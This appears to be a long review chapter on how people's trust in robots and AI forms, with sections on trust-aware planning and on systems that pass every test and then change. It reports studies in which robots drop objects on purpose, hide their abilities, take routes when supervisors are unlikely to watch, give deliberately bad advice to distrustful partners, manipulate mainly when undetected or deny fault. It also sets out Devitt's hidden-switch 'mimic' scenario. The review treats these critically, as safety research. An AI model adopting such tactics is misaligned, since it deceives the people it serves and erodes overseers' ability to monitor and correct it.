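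Some participants did not fit the pattern. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' performance and then settled down, as the model predicts. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely throughout. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust almost all the time, however well the drones did. The average error is of little use for judging the model on this last group, because a model can predict constant distrust accurately without explaining it.

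The model also does not account for the order of events, so nine successes and one failure produce the same a and b whether the failure comes first or last. In Dekarske and colleagues' own experiment, 80 participants searched a grid for odd circles alongside automated searchers, which reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles they found. A model that included timing predicted trust better when the searchers' ability varied from one trial to the next. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people may give extra weight to recent performance. Their earlier analysis had also found that people put more trust in searchers with an easily understood strategy, such as moving back and forth like a lawnmower, a preference that a record of successes and failures cannot represent.

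### Learning from results

The clearest evidence that people respond to a system's record comes from an experiment that showed the record to only some participants. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants first made their own predictions from details such as the couple's ages and their ratings of each other. They then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their own. Some also saw an explanation of which factors had influenced the AI, and some learned after each prediction what the couple had actually done.

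Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI's advice. Someone who first answers 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and changes her answer to 60% has moved halfway, which gives a score of 0.5. This measures reliance, although they call it behavioural trust. Learning the outcomes raised the score by about 0.3 standard deviations in each of two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Explanations had smaller effects, which were inconsistent across the two experiments.

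People who learned the outcomes also behaved as if they were keeping a record. They generally relied on the AI more as they went on, but their reliance dropped immediately after its advice had made their answer worse. People who never learned the outcomes showed neither pattern. Ahn and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, but the findings are close to what Guo and Yang's model would predict.

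The additional reliance did little to improve people's predictions. Seeing the AI's advice reduced average errors in every group, by between 14.6% and 22.1%. Learning the outcomes improved predictions further in the first experiment, but not clearly in the second. One reason could be that a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster. If an AI correctly gives ten couples a 60% chance of wanting a second date, about four will still say no. A person who counts each of those as a failure will lose trust in a good forecaster. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that some participants distrusted the AI after a single failure. Others changed their predictions more than its advice justified. A person might start at 25%, see the AI predict 50%, and jump to 75%.

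The same pattern appears over longer periods. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings with advice from an AI. Participants made 30 decisions over three sessions and received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. With experience, they relied more on the AI, their estimates became more accurate, and their first guesses moved closer to the AI's. This last change is ambiguous, because people's guesses would also move closer to the AI's if both were approaching the right answer, even if people had learned nothing about the AI.

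Participants stayed anchored to their first estimates, so their final answers usually fell between those estimates and the AI's recommendations. Those who moved further towards the AI made smaller errors, which suggests that most people relied on it too little. Also seeing the company's credit score from the previous year increased reliance on the AI only when that score was close to the AI's recommendation. When the two conflicted, people went back to their own judgement. Participants stayed slightly closer to their first estimates when the advice came from a person, so a particular dislike of machines cannot explain their caution.

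Performance also affects whether people will hand over a whole task. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) had 373 Italian adults build a virtual tower of four blocks with the help of a small humanoid robot. Participants chose each move online and watched a video of the robot carrying it out. The robot either completed the tower or failed, and it was either friendly or grumpy. The friendly robot stood up, gestured and told participants how great it was to work together, while the grumpy one stayed seated and complained that moving the pieces was boring.

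Participants' belief in the robot's ability averaged 4.61 out of 6 when it succeeded and 2.96 when it failed, a very large difference of 1.72 standard deviations. They were also willing to delegate more of the next tower to the successful robot. Their average score was 3.91 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the robot that failed. (The methods section describes this scale in reverse, but the results treat a higher score as more delegation.) Friendliness made people feel warmer towards the robot, but had no clear overall effect on their belief in its ability or their willingness to delegate.

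This is encouraging evidence against induced trust, because a pleasant manner did not persuade people to overlook a failure. But anyone can see whether a tower has the right blocks in it, and people may depend more on a robot's manner when they can't judge its work. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) cites recent evidence that a robot's attentiveness also influences whether people believe it can do its job. Friendliness also had some effect on delegation in Cantucci and colleagues' experiment. When the friendly robot made extra moves on its own initiative, people delegated more to it if it was competent and less if it was not. They did not react this way when the grumpy robot took the initiative.

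### Abandoning a system after an error

The best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's mistakes is *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, and had to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

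Part of this result fits a running record. A person who expects machines to be nearly perfect might start with trust of 0.95. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and each failure counts twice as much as a success, watching it will bring her trust down towards 0.82. She has corrected an unrealistic expectation, while someone who started with the same expectation and never watched the algorithm would still hold it.

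It is harder to explain why people would then choose a worse human forecaster, but they may judge machines and humans by different standards. Suppose a person counts a machine's failures double but gives equal weight to a human's successes and failures. Trust in a human who is right 85% of the time would settle at 0.85, above the 0.82 for the better machine. With these illustrative weights, someone could keep an accurate record of both forecasters and still pick the less accurate one.

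Later work suggests that people don't necessarily abandon a system after an error. In a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This fits the evidence that people value control for its own sake. In the speed-dating experiments, participants also relied less on the AI after bad advice, but reliance still grew overall among those who learned the outcomes. They could choose how closely to follow the AI and had several chances to change their minds. In Dietvorst and colleagues' original work, the choice was all or nothing, so a modest loss of trust could lead to complete rejection.

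### The robot that people followed anyway

The strongest challenge to the idea of trust as a running record comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide each of 26 participants to a conference room, which it did badly for half of them. Artificial smoke then set off a fire alarm, and the robot offered to guide them out. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier.

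Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. When it performed badly, it led the participant into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. During the alarm, the robot, lit with red LEDs, stood in the smoky hallway and pointed its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Participants could instead have left through the doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs.

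Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot had become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under time pressure. If so, this is a clear case of induced trust. A sign and some lights would look just as impressive on a robot that could not find the exit, and the participants had more evidence about this robot's navigation than about any of its other abilities.

However, the experiment cannot show that the earlier failure had no effect on trust. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so a moderate fall in trust would not have changed the result. In Guo and Yang's model, for example, one failure could reduce a newcomer's trust from 0.91 to 0.77, which might still be enough for her to follow. Participants may also have thought that a robot's wandering on the way to a conference room was weak evidence of whether it knew the emergency exits.

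People were less compliant when the robot made mistakes during the emergency. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot directed participants towards a dark room blocked by furniture. They began to question its directions, but most still did not leave the way they had come in.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports virtual experiments by members of the same team that produced a different result. Participants had to find their way out of two mazes on a computer, each time with the option of following a robot. In one version, 106 participants were offered a bonus of up to $1 for a quick exit. In the other, 129 participants had to escape a simulated emergency within 60 seconds to "survive". The robot either led them straight to the exit, took a long detour, or stopped at a dead end.

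In the emergency version, about half of the people whose robot had failed chose it again, compared with 29 of the 30 whose robot had done well. Reported trust fell by a similar amount. A single failure had a large effect, as expected if trust is a running record. The effect was about the same whether the robot had taken a detour or stopped in the wrong place.

In the bonus version, reported trust fell just as far after a failure, but 42 of the 60 people whose robot had failed chose it again. Twenty of those 42 relied on the robot without saying that they trusted it. Some were curious about what it would do, and some thought its help was better than none.

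Half of the people in the virtual emergency abandoned a failed robot, while nobody did in the smoky building. The virtual setting alone may not explain the difference. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered study that repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality and found similar exit choices and similar trust in the robot. However, that study did not compare good robots with bad ones, and virtual reality is more immersive than a maze on a web page.

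A more likely explanation is that the mazes gave people time to think. Before each maze, they had to decide whether they wanted the robot's help, and it had already failed at the same task. In the building, the robot was already pointing the way when participants opened the door, and they had to act during an alarm. People may keep track of a machine's performance and still not take it into account when they are in a hurry.

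A robot can also persuade people to follow it by what it says. In the simulated evacuations in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty et al., 2020), people were more likely to follow a robot's directions against the movement of a crowd if the robot explained them. Following the robot is reasonable if its explanation is true. But a robot that is wrong about the exit can also explain its choice, and people running from a fire have little chance to check.

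### What the record leaves out

Guo and Yang's model does not account for a system's motives. Guo and colleagues describe it as "primarily ability-centric" and recommend that future models include benevolence and integrity. Hussein and colleagues, who also centre trust on performance, state the underlying assumption that the machine will not deceive. If it might, a good record can be misleading. Every smooth booking by the holiday assistant that favours paying hotels would add to *a*, and its user would trust it more and more.

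The model also assumes that each result is either a success or a failure, and that the user learns it immediately. But people often miss failures. Six participants in the bonus version of the maze experiment did not realise that their robot had performed badly. In pilot tests, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it endlessly searched the maze before they realised it had failed.

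Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and the user notices only half of its mistakes. She will think it is right 95% of the time, and her trust will settle at 0.90 instead of the 0.82 it would reach if she noticed every mistake. Her trust then looks perfectly calibrated, but only because missing some failures offsets the extra weight she gives to the others. If she became better at spotting mistakes, her trust would fall even though the system had not changed.

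The model also does not account for difficulty. In it, a driverless taxi gains as much trust from driving on an empty road at noon as from crossing a busy junction in a snowstorm. The resulting trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, and more rides in good weather will not correct that.

Difficulty matters most when someone else decides which tasks the user sees. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on easy tasks and 50% of the time on hard ones. If half of its tasks are hard, a user who sees them all will have trust of 0.59. If the company demonstrates only the easy ones, or the system passes the hard ones to human staff, her trust will rise to 0.98, even though the successes are real and she has counted them correctly.

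A user can learn from other people's experience as well as her own. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, so that one person's trust in a robot also changes when a teammate reports how much he trusts it. This would help the user if her teammate had seen the robot attempt the hard tasks. But the model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, and even an honest teammate will pass on the same false impression if he has watched the same demonstration.

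## Robots that plan around their partner's trust

A robot that can predict how people's trust will change can plan around that change. In trust-aware planning, researchers give a robot a model of how its successes and failures affect trust, a model of how people act at each level of trust, and a score to maximise. They don't usually tell it to gain or lose trust. Some of the resulting plans have built trust that the robot deserved. In others, the robot has failed on purpose, concealed what it could do, or given bad advice because its model predicted that people would do the opposite.

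### Planning around something hidden

The usual tool is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process breaks a task into steps. At each step the world is in some state, and the robot takes an action that leads to a new state and a reward. "Markov" means the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. "Partially observable" means the robot cannot detect part of the state.

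Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a POMDP for a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches. When the arm moves towards an object, the person can let it continue or step in and pick up the object herself. The state consists of the objects left on the table, which the robot can detect, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't. Trust stands in for everything that has happened so far, so the robot doesn't need to keep a full history. At each step, the robot does the following:

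1. It starts with a probability for each level of trust.
2. For each object it could reach for, it calculates how likely the person is to step in, and how the outcome would change her trust.
3. It chooses the object that gives the highest expected reward over the whole of the remaining task.
4. It observes whether the person steps in, and updates the probabilities.

The update follows Bayes' rule. Suppose trust is either high or low, and both are equally likely. A trusting person lets the robot take a certain object 90% of the time, and a distrustful person 40% of the time. If the person lets the robot take it, the probability of high trust rises from 50% to 69%. If she steps in, it drops to 14%.

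Planning ahead can lead a robot to build trust. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a person would let the robot take a valuable object now, and a 60% chance after watching it move a few less valuable ones. The robot will earn more on average by moving the less valuable objects first, even though nobody programmed it to seek trust.

### Bottles before the wine glass

In Chen and colleagues' task, the table held three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The team earned 1 point if the robot cleared a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team lost no points if the robot dropped a bottle, but lost 4 if it dropped the can and 9 if it broke the glass. If the person stepped in, the team earned nothing for that object. Letting the robot take the glass therefore gains points on average only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, while letting it try a bottle carries no risk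 of losing points.

Chen and colleagues built their models of trust and behaviour from the ratings and choices of 222 people who watched videos of the robot. Trust generally rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell most when it had been high. People with more trust stepped in less often, especially for the glass. A model that included trust fitted their choices slightly better than one that didn't, but it had more adjustable parameters, which tends to improve the fit anyway.

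Chen and colleagues then compared the trust-aware robot with one that ignored trust. The robot that ignored trust moved the glass first, then the can and finally the bottles. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. Neither robot dropped anything. In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-aware robot's partners stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than the other robot's partners. In an experiment with a real robot and 20 people, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

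Average trust followed a similar path in both groups, perhaps because an early success with the glass impressed people enough to make up for the times they had stepped in. The trust-aware robot's advantage came from attempting the glass when people were already willing to allow it. Their trust was also justified, because the robot could do the whole job.

In a further simulation, the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try had an expected reward of −7.8, so the person should step in. Chen and colleagues also cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 and allowed the robot to drop objects on purpose. The best policy began with the can, to test the person's trust. If she let the robot take it, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles to make her more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. Dropping all three bottles loses 0.9 points, much less than the expected loss of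 7.8 from letting the robot try the glass.

A robot that maximised trust instead of the team's reward did worse, scoring −1.65 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, against −1.36 for the reward-maximising robot. It reached for the glass first, when people were most likely to step in and so not see it fail. Maximising trust gave it an incentive to conceal its weakness, whereas the reward-maximising robot had a reason to warn the person.

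However, the warning was misleading. The person would be right not to trust the robot with the glass, but wrong to conclude that it couldn't handle bottles. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm cannot speak. But a printed label saying that it often drops glasses would have given the same warning honestly.

### What easy tasks can hide

Success with a bottle is weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass, yet Guo and Yang's Beta model counts both successes equally. With a weight of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, trust in a system that is right 60% of the time settles at:

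(0.6 × 10) / (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20) = 0.43

Suppose the same system is right 98% of the time on easy cases, and shows the user only those. Trust then settles at:

(0.98 × 10) / (0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 20) = 0.96

If half of all cases are easy, a system with these figures is right on only 22% of the hard ones. A user who has seen only easy cases will probably get a wrong answer the first time she relies on the system for a hard one, and she may be slow to learn from this. If she started with a = 100 and b = 50 and then watched 100 typical easy cases, her trust would be 0.92. Her trust would then fall below 0.5 only after about 74 hard cases.

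This is induced trust, because starting with easy tasks would build just as much trust in a system that failed every hard one. But starting with easy tasks can be good teaching. A new surgeon begins with simple operations, but her supervisor knows they are simple and will be there for the first difficult one. A system misleads its user if it hides how easy the early tasks are, or if its early record leads her to stop checking before the hard ones arrive. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, argue that robots should encourage trust that matches their skills. By that standard, a robot that has moved only bottles should make clear that it has not yet shown it can handle glass.

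Participants in the table-clearing experiments could tell a bottle from a glass and could step in at any time. The planner chose a different order of tasks for a robot that broke glasses, so for someone who knew how the robot planned, moving the bottles first was some evidence that it could handle the glass.

That evidence would disappear if the robot had a different reward. Suppose a manufacturer earned money whenever its robot picked up a glass, and lost nothing when one broke. The planner might then move the bottles first no matter how clumsy the robot was, and the person would see the same early successes.

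### Earning trust to avoid supervision

A robot can also use trust to reduce how closely people watch it. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, studied a robot with a more accurate map than its supervisor. Its most efficient route could look wrong to the supervisor, who could stop the robot if she was watching. When her trust was low, the robot took the route she expected, even if it was inefficient. When her trust was high, it took the most efficient route, because she was less likely to be watching.

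In the experiment, participants earned points when the robot succeeded and could earn more by labelling images instead of monitoring it. Compared with a robot that always took the expected route, the trust-aware robot greatly reduced the combined cost of its own actions and people's monitoring. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the last round was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for a robot that chose between the two routes at random, and 0.39 for one that always took the efficient route. Trust grew fastest in the robot that always took the expected route.

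The supervisor benefits if the robot's map is correct. But in Zahedi and Sreedharan's model, her trust can rise because she isn't watching. If she looks away while the robot takes a strange route and later learns that it reached its goal, she trusts it more. Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge that aiming for complete trust is acceptable only because they assume the robot understands the task correctly. If it might not, they suggest that the robot account for the chance of an unobserved failure when planning and penalize it heavily.

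The experiment provides little evidence about that danger because it left out the people who would have been least likely to notice a mistake. Zahedi and Sreedharan recruited 79 people but excluded those who had monitored the robot in three or fewer of the ten rounds, because they had seen too little of its behaviour.

### One plate instead of two

Chen's robot shared its partner's goal, but Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, considered a robot whose goal may differ from its partner's. The person has to work out the robot's goal from its actions. In this study, a trusting person is one who assumes that the robot isn't choosing those actions to influence her. This kind of trust concerns the robot's integrity more than its competence.

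In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Both score one point for every plate on the table at the end. In each round, they also lose points for their own effort, equal to the square of the number of plates they carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's multiplier.

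The robot's best plan depends on how it models the person. Losey and Sadigh compared four models. In the rational and trusting cases below, the person starts fairly confident that the robot's effort cost is low.

| Model of the person | Plates the robot carries | Plates the person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservative:** she already knows the robot's effort cost | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
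| **Optimistic:** the robot can make her believe any effort cost | None | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Rational:** she knows the robot may try to mislead her | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| **Trusting:** she assumes it isn't trying to mislead her | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trick in the last row works because the person trusts the robot to act honestly. Carrying two plates in a round instead of one adds one point but raises the loss from effort from one to four times the effort cost. An honest robot therefore carries two plates whenever its effort cost is below one third, as this robot's is. When the robot carries only one, the person concludes that its effort cost is above one third and carries the next two plates herself. Compared with the honest plan, the robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and three plates reach the table instead of four.

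A rational person allows for the trick, so a single plate doesn't convince her. But to protect herself, she also needs some prior knowledge of what the robot can easily do. If she starts with no idea of the robot's effort cost and treats every value from 0 to 1.5 as equally likely, the robot can get her to carry plates too.

This kind of influence doesn't always harm the person. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced its partner to take over, and both did better than under the conservative or optimistic plans. The tactic could backfire if the simulated partner didn't learn from the robot's actions.

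Losey and Sadigh also asked ten volunteers to balance a virtual pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get people more involved. The volunteers did more of the work with this version, though the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They felt they understood this robot about as well as an ordinary helper, but agreed much less that it shared their goal (an average of 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the ordinary helper).

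Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled its human partners. That seems only partly right, because the robot also earned a reward for involving people, so its goal differed from theirs. Similar tactics might help in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's assistance.

A robot that hides its abilities can sometimes help its team do better, even when the person and the robot share a goal. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, give the example of a person building a tower with a robot that may or may not be able to reach the large blocks. Sometimes the best plan is for the robot to use small blocks either way, so the person never finds out whether it can reach the large ones. This is more likely when the task is short or the person learns slowly, because the person would have little time to use what they learned.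 In studies with 43 people, participants scored higher in short tasks with a robot that hid its abilities, and rated it about as highly as one that revealed them.

### Bad advice to a distrustful partner

Guo and colleagues used the Beta model to simulate a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. Under the weights the researchers gave to injury and lost time, the penalty for entering a dangerous site is 110 points without gear and 61 with it, and the penalty for entering a safe site is 6 points without gear and 50 with it.

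The chance that the person follows the robot's advice equals her trust. Guo and colleagues compared two models of what she does when she doesn't follow it. In the disuse model, she ignores the robot and relies on less accurate information from before the mission. In the reverse-psychology model, she does the opposite of what the robot advises.

Suppose her trust is 0.33 and the robot is certain that a site is dangerous. Under the reverse-psychology model, if the robot advises her to wear the gear, she will probably leave it off, and the expected loss is 94 points. If it advises her not to wear the gear, she will probably put it on, and the expected loss is 77 points. The bad advice also counts as a failure, which lowers her trust and makes her even more likely to do the opposite of what the robot advises next time. The robot's best policy is therefore to drive her trust down and keep advising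 the opposite of what would help her.

The table gives average results over 10,000 simulated missions for an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's assumption about a distrustful person | What she actually does | Robot's reward | Task score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does the opposite | The opposite | Task only | −768 | 0.22 |
| She does the opposite | The opposite | Task plus trust-seeking bonus | −833 | 0.35 |
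| She does the opposite | Ignores the advice | Task only | −809 | 0.22 |
| She ignores the advice | Ignores the advice | Task only | −711 | 0.48 |

This manipulation lowers trust, whereas Devitt feared a machine that would win it. The robot uses the person's distrust to steer her, and its bad advice then justifies that distrust. The manipulation also depends on the reverse-psychology model, which Guo and colleagues did not test on people. They support the model with research on how people treat each other, not how they treat robots.

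The manipulation disappeared when the robot assumed that a distrustful person would ignore its advice, because bad advice would then gain nothing. When the robot wrongly assumed reverse psychology, meaning that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, the team's score fell from −711 to −809. A designer who is unsure how people behave therefore has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to avoid assuming reverse psychology.

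### Rewarding the robot for trust

To reduce the manipulation, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus whenever its advice turned out to be correct. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site and shrinks almost to nothing by the last. It reduced the manipulation but lowered the score by 65 points, and final trust was only 0.35, barely above its starting level. The robot could still manipulate the person at the last site, where the bonus was too small to matter. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the score by only about 3 points, because honest advice was already close to the best policy.

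*Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) presents a way to limit in advance how much task reward a robot gives up to build trust. The method assigns a number, called a potential, to each state of trust. After each step, the robot receives a bonus equal to the new potential, slightly discounted, minus the old one. When the bonuses are summed with the same discount, the intermediate potentials cancel out, leaving only those at the start and end. By limiting how much the final potential can vary, a designer can guarantee that the robot gives up no more than a chosen amount of task reward.

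In the simulation, a limit of zero did not stop the manipulation. A limit of 30 points made the robot give honest advice at somewhat lower levels of trust, and a limit of 300 made it honest in most cases. With high limits, the robot's total score was higher when it started with little trust. This need not give it an incentive to destroy trust, because the formula subtracts the potential at the start, which the robot cannot change.

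The method can also steer trust towards a chosen level instead of raising it as far as possible. This is closer to calibration, but the designer has to know how much trust the robot merits. A target that is too high would make overtrust one of the robot's goals.

Rewarding trust can also teach a robot to hide its manipulation. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulated a card game in which a robot advises its partner whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. The robot knows whether the opponent has cheated, but the partner doesn't. When rewarded only for the team's performance, the robot learned to give a distrustful partner the opposite of the right advice. The partner's decisions were correct 73% of the time when her trust was low.

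Always including trust in the reward reduced that figure to 54%. A version that included it only when trust was low reduced it to 42%, which was worse than the 53% she achieved with random advice. This version used reverse psychology much less often when the opponent was cheating (192 times instead of 3,484) but more often when the opponent was honest (1,468 times instead of 454).

The difference is that an accusation turns the cards face up. If the opponent has cheated and the robot advises against an accusation, a distrustful partner accuses anyway and sees that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest and the robot advises an accusation, she doesn't accuse, the cards stay face down, and her trust doesn't change. Yu and colleagues present this behavior as a good balance between trust and performance, but the robot has also learned to manipulate its partner mainly when she won't find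 out. A bonus for correct advice would avoid this problem, provided someone checked the advice even when the partner could not.

### Keeping trust after a failure

Recent work has extended these models to cover what a robot says after it fails. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital, either by sending a robot alone or by steering it themselves. Robots sent alone succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, the robot denied being at fault, apologised and promised to do better, or gave a short or long explanation.

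Mangalindan and colleagues used 16 people's choices to estimate how each message affected trust, which they modeled as a hidden state, either high or low. After a failure, high trust had an 88% chance of staying high with a denial, 83% with a short explanation, 74% with a long one and 67% with an apology. Only the long explanation had much chance of restoring low trust, at 10%. With so few participants, the small gap between a denial and a short explanation may be due to chance.

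A message that preserved high trust encouraged participants to send the robot alone, even though steering it earned more on average. A successful solo delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending the robot alone earned an average of 12.5 points. Steering it always earned 30.

Mangalindan and colleagues hope their model will help robots adjust people's trust in real time. They advise against denials that deceive people, but their estimates don't distinguish true denials from false ones, so a planner that used the estimates only to keep trust high would choose denial whether or not it was true. Denial may also be less effective in other settings. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which it sometimes did worse than saying nothing, and others in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as failures accumulated.

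### Drivers who learn to push back

A robot's influence can also fade as people adapt. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that merges in front of a human driver. The driver may slow down the first few times, then start accelerating to block it. The paper proposes that robots plan for how their actions will change people's future behaviour as well as their immediate response. In studies with a drone and a driving simulator, this approach maintained the robot's influence over more than 25 interactions.

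A robot can maintain influence over its partner by being unpredictable, but this can reduce the partner's trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tested this trade-off with 30 people in a driving simulator. Each person encountered three versions of a merging car 20 times. One version was predictable and accommodating, one was unpredictable and assertive, and one switched between the two styles when drivers stopped giving way.

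Drivers exploited the predictable car and gave it less room over time. The switching car got them to yield about as well as the unpredictable one did. Drivers trusted the switching car more than the unpredictable one (median 3 versus 2 out of 7), but much less than the predictable one (median 5). Mun and colleagues also ran the switching controller on a real vehicle, which merged successfully in repeated encounters with a human driver.

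Participants rated whether they trusted the car to behave safely, but the controller's measure of trust depends on how predictably the car gives way. A separate limit on risk is meant to keep the car safe. If a designer loosened that limit, the car could become more dangerous but still give way just as predictably, and so score just as well on trust.

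## A system that passes every test and then changes

The partners of the planning robots in the previous section could at least have noticed the robots' behaviour changing. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, imagined a robot that gives no sign that it will change. Malevolent programmers design it to earn trust over a long time, like an undercover agent. It passes hundreds of tests in real situations and thousands in simulation, and satisfies the regulators. In 2025, when it is deeply embedded in society, it switches to a secret objective it has had from the start. Devitt concluded that nobody could have predicted the switch from the robot's record.

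### Green emeralds and grue ones

The story rests on Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, which is reasoning from things we have observed to things we haven't. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue", which depends on a chosen date, such as the start of 2025. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined before 2025 was therefore both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date.

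Devitt's formal definition of grue does not require any emerald to change colour, although the informal description in the same chapter, in which grue things look green until a certain time and blue afterwards, suggests that it does. The robot fits the formal definition if its individual actions take the place of the emeralds. Later events don't change the fact that each action before 2025 was loyal, so the doubt concerns only the actions that nobody has seen yet.

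Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the language we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". In his view, we can rely on "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions, and "grue" has no such history.

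That reply is less reassuring about machines. We know of no process that would turn newly discovered emeralds blue after a certain date, and nobody would gain from one. But software that changes its behaviour is common. A free trial stops working after thirty days. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. We know how a robot could be made to switch, and sometimes someone would gain from it, so an inspector should take the possibility more seriously than a jeweller takes the possibility that emeralds are grue.

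### What 300 passed tests can tell an inspector

The inspector can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a clean record should change her mind. Suppose she initially sees a 95% chance that the robot is sound, a 4% chance that it is unreliable, and a 1% chance that it is a mimic, which does its job well until it switches. Sound robots and mimics pass each test with probability 0.999, and unreliable robots pass with probability 0.95. These figures are illustrative.

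After each run of passes, she multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance that such a robot would pass every test, then divides each result by their sum. A sound robot and the mimic each have a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, while the unreliable robot has about one chance in five million.

| Tests passed in a row | Sound | Unreliable | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
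| 0 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 30 | 98.05% | 0.91% | 1.03% |
| 100 | 98.93% | 0.03% | 1.04% |
| 300 | 98.96% | 0.000001% | 1.04% |

The tests reduced the chance that something is wrong with the robot from 5% to 1.04%, so they were worth doing. But they removed only the doubt about its competence. A sound robot was 95 times as likely as a mimic before the first test, and that ratio would be the same after a million passes. The mimic's probability rises slightly because the tests all but rule out an unreliable robot.

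A mimic might even pass more reliably than a sound robot. If a mimic never failed a test, 300 passes would raise the probability that the robot is a mimic to 1.40%, because a sound robot would have had a 26% chance of failing at least once.

The inspector could tell the two robots apart by testing them under the conditions that cause the switch. If she thought of setting the robot's clock to 2025, one test might be enough. But she doesn't know that the trigger is a date, and there are far more possible triggers than she could try.

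Users who judge the robot by its record are no better off. In Guo and Yang's Beta model, 300 successes would raise their trust by the same amount whether the robot was reliable or only mimicking a reliable one. That long record would also make them slow to lose trust after the mimic's behavior changed.

### When honesty stops paying

Devitt's robot changes its behaviour on a fixed date, but an enemy that could choose when to change would wait for a good opportunity. The economist Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed this problem as a repeated game between a decision-maker and an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend wants the same outcome as the decision-maker and always tells the truth, while an enemy wants the opposite. Only the adviser knows the facts beforehand, but the decision-maker learns the truth after each decision. Lying carries no direct penalty and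 no contract binds the adviser, so only its past conduct can make it credible.

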